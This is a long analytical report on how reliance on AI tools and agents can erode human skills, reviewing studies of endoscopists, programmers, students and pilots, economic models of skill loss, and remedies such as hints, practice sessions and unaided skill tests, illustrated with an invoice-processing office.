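Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on their software's automated functions. When the firm switched to a less automated product, the accountants found they could no longer carry out one of their own accounting processes. The same researchers had reported a similar case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), in which an IT service firm discontinued a program that handled the accounting and reporting for its fixed assets (long-lasting property such as buildings and equipment) and discovered the deskilling only afterwards.

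Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. As people rely more on the software, they and their managers become complacent. They pay less attention to what the software is doing, to maintaining their knowledge and to checking the results. Their skills weaken, which makes them rely on the software even more. One accountant said that with automation you don't "contemplate the deep origin of things". Staff and managers may not notice the loss while the software works.

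A case study like this can show how a skill disappears, but not how often this happens or how long it takes. The software predates agents built on language models. Such an agent can explain an accounting entry when asked, which might slow the loss of skill. It can also handle exceptions that older software passed to a person, which would leave staff with even less practice.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

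The best-known measurement of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

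In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

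This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so the AI may not have caused the fall. The patients could have been different, for instance if doctors tended to save the AI for people at higher risk. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for known differences, but that adjustment can't correct for differences nobody recorded. Three months is also a short time, and detection rates may vary with the season.

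In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) questioned what the fall meant, proposing that endoscopists may have reallocated their skills. If a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on reaching hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this shift is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The distinction is sensible, but the AI was absent in the Polish examinations. If the fall was real, doctors missed adenomas in some patients that they would previously have found.

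In another letter, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that doctors learn to look for the AI's markings instead of the growths themselves, and that trainees might never develop the wider visual search that good endoscopists use. They cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI and more often mistook normal tissue for growths. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials should test them.

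One of those co-authors, Yuichi Mori, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations as each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no lasting gain or loss among the less experienced doctors.

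The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with an unaided rate of about 23% to 31% after AI, and the low end would be a fall of about five percentage points.

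A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is more reassuring, since unaided detection rates did not fall after AI was introduced. An editorial on it is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. However, Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve with experience over such a long period, which could hide a loss caused by AI. Together, the colonoscopy studies make deskilling a reasonable concern but don't establish it as a general effect of working with AI.

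### Learning a new code library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people who were learning a new skill, unlike the experienced endoscopists, who might lose one they already had. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once, to complete two short tasks with it. A random half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution on request, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

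The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research. The gap reported in their paper is smaller, at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in finding this result.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether people can identify what is wrong with code and why. Anyone who oversees AI-written code needs this ability. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, and more of their errors involved Trio's central ideas. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors taught them how the library works. This is plausible, although the researchers hadn't preregistered the breakdown by question type.

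The AI group was also only slightly faster, finishing in about 23 minutes on average compared with about 25 for the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. At every level of experience, those who worked without AI scored higher on average.

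Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group's screens and identified six patterns of use:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
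| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the library scored about 69% on average, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 who mostly had it do the work averaged about 33%. This second group wasn't faster overall, because those who kept asking the assistant to fix their code took so long. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that the benefit comes from thinking about the code.

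The programmers chose these patterns themselves, so the table can't show that asking for explanations caused the higher scores. Stronger or more curious programmers may ask better questions, and an average from two people is weak evidence. The random assignment does show that access to the assistant lowered scores on a quiz taken shortly afterwards, but not whether the programmers would still have been behind after a month of using Trio at work.

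The experiment also didn't include a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss because people who use them do even less of the work. This seems likely for people who accept an agent's code without reading it, since they resemble the participants who had the assistant write everything. A programmer who questions the agent's plan and studies its changes might learn much more. To find out, researchers would have to give some learners an agent and later test them without it.

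### Ten minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger trials, with 1,222 people in total, on skills that most adults already have. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 73% and skipped 11%.

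Some of that gap probably came from the researchers' exclusion rules, which removed people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. The rules removed 41 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI, who could get the answers from the chatbot. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

Liu and colleagues fixed this in the second trial by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to six points, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%. The AI users skipped 10% of the problems and the others 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The third trial used reading comprehension and found a bigger effect. People who had used AI answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped significantly more questions,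 8% compared with 1%.

In the second trial, the loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern among programmers, but in both studies people chose how to use the AI.

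Another result from the trial shows why that choice matters. People who had access to the chatbot but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had no chatbot. Neither group got any help, so the people who chose not to use the chatbot were probably better at fractions or more motivated. The same could be true of people who asked for hints. The groups had similar scores on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems, so it was a weak measure of ability.

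The trials provide good evidence that a short period of AI help can lower people's performance immediately afterwards, but the reason is less clear. People who used AI may have missed practice that the others got, or found it tiresome to work alone after a quarter of an hour of easy answers. Their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right, so they had less reason to keep trying than a clerk who could lose her job over a mistake. The trials don't show that such brief use of a chatbot makes people forget skills they already had, such as working with fractions.

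In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how often people ask for help from how much thinking they still do. In their experiment, 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. Some could give up a few points to have a simulated assistant that was always right reveal the position of one object. The researchers randomly varied how many points this took and later tested everyone without the assistant.

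People without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute between the first and last tests, and those who could easily get AI help improved by 1.32. This difference is weak evidence of an effect, and accuracy on the last test was about the same in all groups. In a statistical model, people who spent more time on a puzzle before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests was not linked to improvement. This is only an association, but it suggests that a clerk who works out an answer before consulting the agent may keep learning even if she consults it often.

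In the puzzle study, people's performance with the help led Wu and colleagues to overestimate how well those people would do alone. Managers could make the same mistake with a new clerk, whose record of correct invoices may reflect the agent's ability more than his own.

### When AI help teaches

Some forms of AI help leave people better at a task. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group, whose chatbot used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and showed no clear loss on the exam. Bastani and colleagues assigned the type of help at random, so the trial is much stronger evidence for hints than a comparison of people who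 chose to ask for them.

The hints prevented most of the harm but didn't clearly improve exam results. In a trial of 211 students by Contractor and Reyes, which Fan also reviews, access to an assistant did raise scores on a later test without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. The students who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another trial, 968 adults practised responding with empathy themselves while an AI gave feedback on their attempts, and they improved considerably.

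But making people work harder doesn't always help. In a trial with 329 students, those only prompted to reflect on their work were less likely to revise it than those told what to change. Combining the two was most effective. A question like "What do you notice about this invoice?" won't help a new clerk much if they don't know what a credit note is.

Some evidence from workplaces is also encouraging. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites a study of call-centre staff whose AI assistant suggested replies to customers. During outages, these staff still handled chats faster than before they got the assistant, so they had apparently learned something from its suggestions.

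A three-month experiment with patent lawyers, also cited by Yao, had more mixed results. The lawyers wrote better drafts while using AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the tool, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. More of them produced either good or poor work, perhaps because some had learned from the AI and others had let it do their thinking. An employer who looked only at the average would miss the juniors who were falling behind.

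### Why usage data can't show whether people are learning

Fan argues that AI companies' records of millions of conversations can't show whether people are losing skills or failing to gain them, because the records show what people produce with AI and not what they could do without it.

Fan uses *Y* for the immediate output, and *K*₀ and *K*₁ for a person's unaided ability before and after a period of AI use. The change in ability is Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀. Suppose two new clerks both process 98% of their invoices correctly with the agent's help, so *Y* is the same for both. Over six months, one clerk's score on a test without the agent rises from 40% to 75%, and the other's rises from 40% to 43%. Δ*K* is 35 points for the first clerk and 3 points for the second, but the agent's logs may look identical.

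The problem is worse because AI companies' data mostly cover skilled work. Fan compared AI use across 670 American occupations and found it much higher in those that normally require a degree. Many of these users are probably applying expertise they already have, which Fan calls the "stock" of skill. The "formation" of new skill is much harder to see. Experiments can measure it, but those Fan reviews have at most about a thousand participants and usually take place in classrooms or online. Fan calls this mismatch the "stock–formation gap".

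A company could close the gap for its own staff by testing them without AI, but the comparison has to be fair. Fan tried to make such a comparison using existing records from 181 university students, who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so the difference in scores is not reliable evidence of AI's effect.

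Data from learning platforms with built-in tests are more useful. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on one such platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily solve. Their results later fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, as one would expect if some students were using AI instead of studying. Other things also changed over those years, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

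Yao analyzed some of the longest records, covering 10,419 competitive programmers on the website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from practice habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, programmers who showed these habits more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain. The link was clear only among people without a record in two elite contests that ban AI. Among those who had reached the contests, it was weaker and could be due to chance.

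Yao's explanation is that the contests' qualifying rounds select people who use AI to practise more effectively and screen out those who use it to avoid practice. This fits the experiments, but good programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt, with or without AI. The practice records also can't show whether someone used a chatbot or a coding agent, but they cover years of real effort by people with strong reasons to improve, which a one-hour experiment can't reproduce.

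Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't show whether AI is damaging skills across the whole population. Most of the experiments tested chat assistants over minutes or weeks, so they provide even less evidence about an office where an agent has done the routine work for three years.

### The calculator comparison

People who doubt the warnings about deskilling often argue that calculators took over much arithmetic without making anyone worse at accounting. Van de Sande and colleagues cite both calculators and autopilots in their letter about the Polish endoscopists. Most people can indeed use calculators without harm. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies of calculators in schools and found that pupils who used them alongside normal teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, when sustained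 use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills, which suggests that calculators could do some harm while children were still learning.

Liu and colleagues argue that an adult can leave fractions to a machine, but a child who never understands them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, an experienced clerk may lose little by letting the agent match simple invoices, while a beginner may need to match some of them to understand the difficult ones.

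A calculator is also much easier to supervise than an agent. It does one job, and the user decides which numbers to enter and what to do with the answer. It almost never makes an arithmetic error, so nobody has to stay good at long division to check it. An agent chooses its own steps, and its mistakes can look like normal work. The autopilot is a closer comparison, because pilots must still be able to fly the plane when it disconnects, as it did on Air France Flight 447.

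Agents may eventually become reliable enough for the calculator comparison to hold for more of their work. If the wholesaler's agent got only one invoice in 10,000 wrong, it would still make about ten mistakes a year. The company might reasonably accept those mistakes if they were small and could be corrected later. It might also let its staff forget how to match ordinary invoices, provided it had another way to pay suppliers during an outage. But it can't let the clerk lose the ability to recognise forged bank details while her review is the only thing that would stop a fraudulent payment.

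## How organisations can keep core skills

A company that relies on its clerk to recognise forged bank details has to make sure she keeps that skill. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core capabilities of each job, then provide enough training and "work exposure" for people to keep their foundational skills. Work exposure is harder to provide than training because it means leaving some real work for people to do. IMDA is concerned that agents take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn from.

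Version 1.5 added a second concern, business continuity, a company's ability to keep operating when something it depends on stops working. IMDA warns that staff may no longer know how to carry out critical processes by hand when an agent malfunctions or becomes unavailable. If the seller's servers are down for three days, the wholesaler's clerks have to process new invoices themselves. If the company switches the agent off because it has been accepting forged emails, the clerks also have to recheck the invoices it has already processed.

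IMDA doesn't explain how to decide which capabilities are core, how much exposure is enough or how to test whether people still have the skills. The case studies in the same chapter, on Workday and Ant International, cover other topics. *Generative AI at Work* is an odd choice as IMDA's example of research on skill loss, because the call-centre staff in that study seem to have learned from their AI assistant.

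The Singapore framework gives more explicit advice on keeping skills than the best-known provisions elsewhere. Neither Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, nor Article 26(2), on competent overseers, mentions the ability to do the work without AI. A regulator could still argue that a recruiter who can no longer assess an application herself isn't competent to oversee an agent that assesses them. The NIST framework's advice on operators' proficiency and the competence requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 could be read in a similar way.

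### Three reasons to keep a skill

Staff may need a skill to take over when the agent fails or to judge its work while it is running. They may also want to keep it for their own sake, whether or not their employer needs it. In the accounts office, each reason picks out different skills:

| Reason | Skills | Who needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over from the agent | Matching invoices by hand, entering them in the ledger, paying through the bank, deciding which suppliers can't wait | Enough people to handle the urgent work |
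| Judging the agent's work | Knowing what a supplier's invoices normally look like, questioning new bank details, tracing a figure to its source | Everyone who approves payments |
| The worker's own career and satisfaction | Closing the monthly accounts, negotiating with suppliers, other skills that employers look for | Anyone who wants to progress or change jobs |

Written instructions can replace much of the knowledge needed to take over from an agent. A clerk who has forgotten how to enter a credit note can look it up and lose ten minutes. Instructions are less useful for judging the agent's work, because a clerk who sees nothing odd about a new bank account has no reason to look anything up. Speed also matters for taking over, but a slow clerk can still judge invoices very well.

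The company has little reason to consider the worker's own interest when it decides what to automate. If the agent closes the monthly accounts reliably, the wholesaler may never need the clerk to know how, but she might need that skill when she applies for a job as an accountant. Matching some invoices by hand serves all three purposes to some extent, so it is a good place to start.

### How airlines keep pilots able to fly

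Airlines have had this problem for decades. Pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing, while automated systems handle the rest. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, nevertheless expects each pilot to be "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft". Its *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises airlines on how to achieve this. The advice isn't binding, but it supplements binding rules that require airline pilots to practise flying by hand in situations such as a stall or the loss of reliable speed readings.

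The FAA wants pilots to practise on ordinary flights as well as in simulators. It says airlines should encourage them to fly a whole departure or arrival by hand occasionally, when the captain judges that the weather, traffic and crew's experience make it sensible. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. It also recommends regular evaluations that include unexpected situations, because a pilot who does well in a familiar exercise may do badly in an unfamiliar one.

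Research on pilots suggests that mental skills need more practice than physical ones. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on simulator tests of 16 Boeing 747 pilots with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft, but only one navigated without the flight computer and made no significant error. With a faulty altimeter and the warning system disabled, all 16 said that something was wrong, but 12 still strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

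Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better in these tests. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar faults. They also found that pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Following the automation closely may help to preserve skills, but a correlation among 16 pilots is weak evidence.

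Physical skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did.

For the clerk, typing an invoice into the ledger is a little like handling a plane's controls, and she would probably remember how to do it after a long break. Tracking what has been paid, what should happen next and whether the figures make sense is more like navigation. If the pattern among pilots also holds in offices, these tracking and checking skills are the ones to practise most often.

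### Where the comparison with offices fails

A pilot who can fly by hand can replace the autopilot, but one skilled clerk can't process as many invoices as an agent. Suppose a wholesaler's agent handles 400 invoices a day and a clerk can process 100. If the wholesaler has kept only two clerks, half the invoices will wait while the agent is down, even if both clerks have kept all their skills. A continuity plan therefore has to cover staffing and priorities as well as skills, for instance by listing the suppliers who would stop deliveries if they weren't paid within a week.

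Airlines also have a regulator that can check their training, whereas nobody outside the wholesaler would notice if it cancelled its practice sessions to save money. But an office can practise much more cheaply than an airline, since its staff can use last year's invoices instead of a simulator. It can also let more skills lapse, because most payments can wait while somebody reads the instructions.

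Aviation hasn't solved the problem either. *Flight rules for clinical AI*, which applies aviation's lessons to medicine, cites the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco as a sign that the problem persists even in a mature safety system.

### Why a well-informed company may let skills decline

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, use an economic model to show that a company can foresee a loss of skill and still choose it. In the model, *S* is a worker's skill, measured by what she produces without AI, and *u* is how intensively she uses AI, from 0 for not at all to 1 for everything. Her output is:

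(1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

The part before the plus sign is what she produces herself. In the rest, *α* is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, and *β* is how much its contribution depends on the user's skill. The last term, *γ*, reduces the value of each further use of AI, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

Using AI also displaces practice. If a worker uses AI for a share *u* of her work, her skill eventually settles at (1 − *u*) times her full potential, so someone who uses AI for half her work ends up with half the skill she could have had. The decision-maker chooses *u* to maximise total output over time, giving less weight to later output.

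Suppose the worker's potential, *α*, *β* and *γ* all equal 1, skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the company discounts the future at 0.1 a year. The company's best choice is then *u* = 0.125. Output rises by about 11% at once, but skill slowly falls by an eighth. After about seven years, output drops below its original level, and it eventually settles 1.6% lower. The early gains are worth more to the company than the later loss, so warning it about skill loss wouldn't change its choice.

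Caosun and Aral sort uses of AI into five types by their long-run effect:

| Use of AI | Long-run result | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | AI isn't worth adopting | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| Partial | Worse than without AI | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts |
| Full | Worse than without AI | Customer-service scripts |
| Partial | Better than without AI | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
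| Full | Better than without AI | Data entry, standard letters |

The invoice agent probably belongs in more than one row. Copying amounts into the ledger is data entry, while deciding whether to pay a disputed invoice is closer to financial analysis. The examples are illustrations, and nobody has measured *α* and *β* for an accounts office. As a rough test, Caosun and Aral suggest looking at who uses the tool most. If experienced staff use it more than beginners do for the same task, it probably rewards expertise, but if beginners use it more, it is more likely to be replacing judgement.

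The "trap" of the title arises when the person who chooses how much AI to use isn't the one who loses the skill. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 26%, but a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker ends up with 14% less skill than if she had chosen. In the model, a team can also split permanently. If the AI helps beginners much more than experts, beginners may rely on it until they have no skill left, while their experienced colleagues use it little and keep improving.

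The model assumes that using AI always reduces skill, so it can't represent a system that teaches people by giving hints. It also leaves out AI failures, which are the wholesaler's main reason to keep a backup.

### Skill as a backup that other employers can hire away

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a company whose AI does a job better than the worker when it functions, but sometimes fails and leaves her to work alone. In each of two periods, the company decides how much to involve her. Involving her more lowers output now, because the AI is better at the job, but gives her more skill for later.

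If workers can't leave, the company builds only as much skill as it needs for a backup. It involves the least skilled workers most, since they learn the most from each hour and their skill costs the least to raise. If the AI becomes more reliable, the company invests less. If the AI does the job better when it is working but fails just as often, the investment doesn't change, because the backup matters only during failures.

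Greater reliability also makes skills harder to maintain, as Bainbridge argued. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of Singh and colleagues' examples, a worker needs 63% involvement to keep her skill when the AI fails 35% of the time, and 92% when it fails only 5% of the time. These rates are invented, but the example shows how a company could lose skills if it bought a more reliable agent and left its practice programme unchanged.

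When workers can leave, another employer may benefit from the practice they got on the job. If workers care little about how much skill a job builds, the company involves them in the work no more than it would if they had to stay, and often less. If they care a lot, the company can attract them by offering work that builds skill, but it then tends to favour people who are already fairly skilled, so beginners may miss out.

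In one of the examples, two companies start out identical, but one ends up involving its workers fully and the other not at all. Both then hire from the same pool of workers, and the company that built no skill earns about 3.6% more per worker. The result depends on the chosen numbers, and in the main version companies can't compete by offering higher wages. Still, it suggests why the wholesaler might hesitate to train clerks whom its competitors could then hire.

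### When practice pays for itself

The wholesaler can estimate more simply whether practice is worth the money. Suppose practice costs €1,000 a month and the chance of a serious outage is 5% each month. Practice then pays for itself if it reduces the loss from each outage by more than €20,000, because 5% of €20,000 is €1,000.

At €40 an hour, €1,000 buys 25 hours of a clerk's time, enough to process about 330 invoices by hand, or 4% of a month's total. In a hypothetical case, a week without the agent would cost €35,000 in late fees, lost discounts and emergency help if nobody could do the work, but €10,000 if practised staff could pay the most urgent bills. Practice would then save €25,000 per outage, or an average of €1,250 a month if the monthly chance of an outage were 5%. At 1%, the average saving would be only €250, and the company would need another reason to continue.

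Better judgement of the agent's work may be that reason. If practice also cut the monthly risk of losing €18,400 to a forged email by two percentage points, it would save another €368 a month on average. With the original 5% chance of an outage, practice would then break even if it saved only €12,640 per outage.

The company should also compare practice with other backups. A bookkeeping firm might agree to stand by for €300 a month and prevent the same outage losses. The extra €700 for practice would then have to be justified by better oversight or by skills that the clerks value.

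A sensible programme can look wasteful after a year without an outage, which has a 54% chance of happening if the monthly risk is 5%. A manager who has spent €12,000 on practice may then cut the programme, particularly if she expects to leave before the next failure.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Singh and colleagues cite a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey in which about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling. Much of the evidence on remedies comes from settings other than offices, and some remedies have more support than others.

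Having the agent give hints instead of answers has the strongest support. In a randomised trial with high-school students, Bastani and colleagues found evidence that hints prevent a loss of skill, but no clear evidence that they teach more. The agent's seller would have to add a training mode, which might tell a new clerk to compare the bank details with the supplier's record instead of telling him to reject the invoice. An experienced clerk with 100 invoices to clear would probably want to turn this mode off.

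Another remedy is to have people attempt a task before they ask the AI. According to Singh and colleagues, the oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. For ten invoices each day, the clerk could decide whether to pay before seeing the agent's answers, which would take about 45 minutes. The evidence that this builds skill is only suggestive, because Wu and colleagues linked longer thinking to more improvement but didn't assign people to wait. Buçinca and colleagues provide better evidence that deciding first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, so the exercise may be worthwhile even if it teaches the clerk little.

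Aviation research offers some support for regular work without the agent, since recent practice predicted how well pilots flew by hand. But pilots who practised a lot may also have been keener or better to begin with. Pilots who had practised instrument faults still did poorly, which suggests that the content of the practice matters too. A monthly session should therefore include surprises, such as a missing order, a credit note or a forged email, as well as ordinary invoices. Nobody knows how often an office needs such sessions. They can also uncover practical problems, such as an expired banking password, before the clerk has to work without the agent in an emergency.

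Reserving some tasks for juniors is the remedy closest to IMDA's idea of work exposure. A new clerk might process 20 invoices a day by hand for the first six months, or about 2,500 invoices, at a cost of some €7,500. According to Singh and colleagues, some hospitals and other institutions require people to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they can use it. The case for this is plausible but indirect. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers supports it, but the experiment took about an hour and didn't follow anyone through the first years of a job. Juniors also need someone to check their work and explain mistakes, or they may practise the wrong method.

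Tests of unaided skill are useful because people are poor judges of their own ability. In *Diminishing Skills?*, published by the Flight Safety Foundation, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high level of skill, but they performed below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five manoeuvres. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes periodically assessing what surgeons can do without AI.

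Caosun and Aral recommend such tests for workers generally, along with asking people to explain their reasoning. Tests can show who needs practice and whether the other remedies are working, but they don't restore skills. The wholesaler could compare clerks who have monthly practice sessions with clerks who don't, although with only a few clerks it would take a long time to see a difference.

Monitoring can also discourage practice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in the airline's flight data. A clerk who makes more mistakes working by hand than with the agent has the same reason to avoid practice if her manager tracks her error rate. The company should leave practice sessions out of its performance figures.

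### Who should pay

IMDA assigns organisations the job of providing training and work exposure. This is fair for the skills needed to take over from the agent or judge its work, because the company saves money by using the agent and relies on its staff when the agent goes wrong. If the company expects a clerk to practise in her own time, she is doing unpaid work to maintain its backup. If it provides no practice, suppliers may be paid late when the agent fails.

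It is harder to decide who should pay for the skills a clerk wants for her own career. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that workers in a competitive market pay for training they can use anywhere by accepting lower wages while they learn. An employer has no reason to pay if a trained worker can immediately get a higher wage elsewhere. But a clerk on a modest salary may not be able to afford a lower wage, and may not know which skills employers will want in five years. Public funding or a levy on employers could spread the cost, and would also make companies that train nobody contribute. Singapore's Skills Development Levy on employers already helps to pay for training.

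A manager who cuts staff practice may have changed jobs before anyone notices the damage. Caosun and Aral therefore suggest tying part of managers' bonuses or promotions to how their staff's skills develop over several years. This would need reliable skill tests, and managers might coach their staff to pass them, as schools sometimes do with exams.

### Skills that may be worth letting go

*The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that the printing press replaced scribes and copyists. Few people would now pay office workers to practise copying books by hand. Practising an obsolete skill takes time from other things. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that people may gain new skills, such as designing systems or evaluating AI output, while they lose old ones. A clerk who no longer types invoices might learn to negotiate better payment terms.

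A company can also use the three reasons for keeping a skill to help identify which skills it can drop. The wholesaler could let its staff forget how to type invoices quickly if slow typing would be good enough in an outage, nobody needs speed to judge the agent's work, and other employers no longer ask for it. But typing also taught clerks what a normal invoice looks like, so the company might still have them read a sample of invoices after they stop typing them.

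Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University quoted in a Communications of the ACM article, argues that people must keep some core literacy and be able to account for their actions. The article's examples of "non-negotiable" skills are verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analysing information. This list is a sensible minimum for schools, but it is too general to help the wholesaler decide which parts of invoice processing to practise.

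The company should decide before its last experienced clerk retires, while she can still write down the procedure and teach someone else. It should also check what its backup depends on. A bookkeeping firm on standby is useful only if its staff can process invoices by hand or it uses a different agent. If the firm bought the same agent from the same seller, both offices could lose their agents at the same time.
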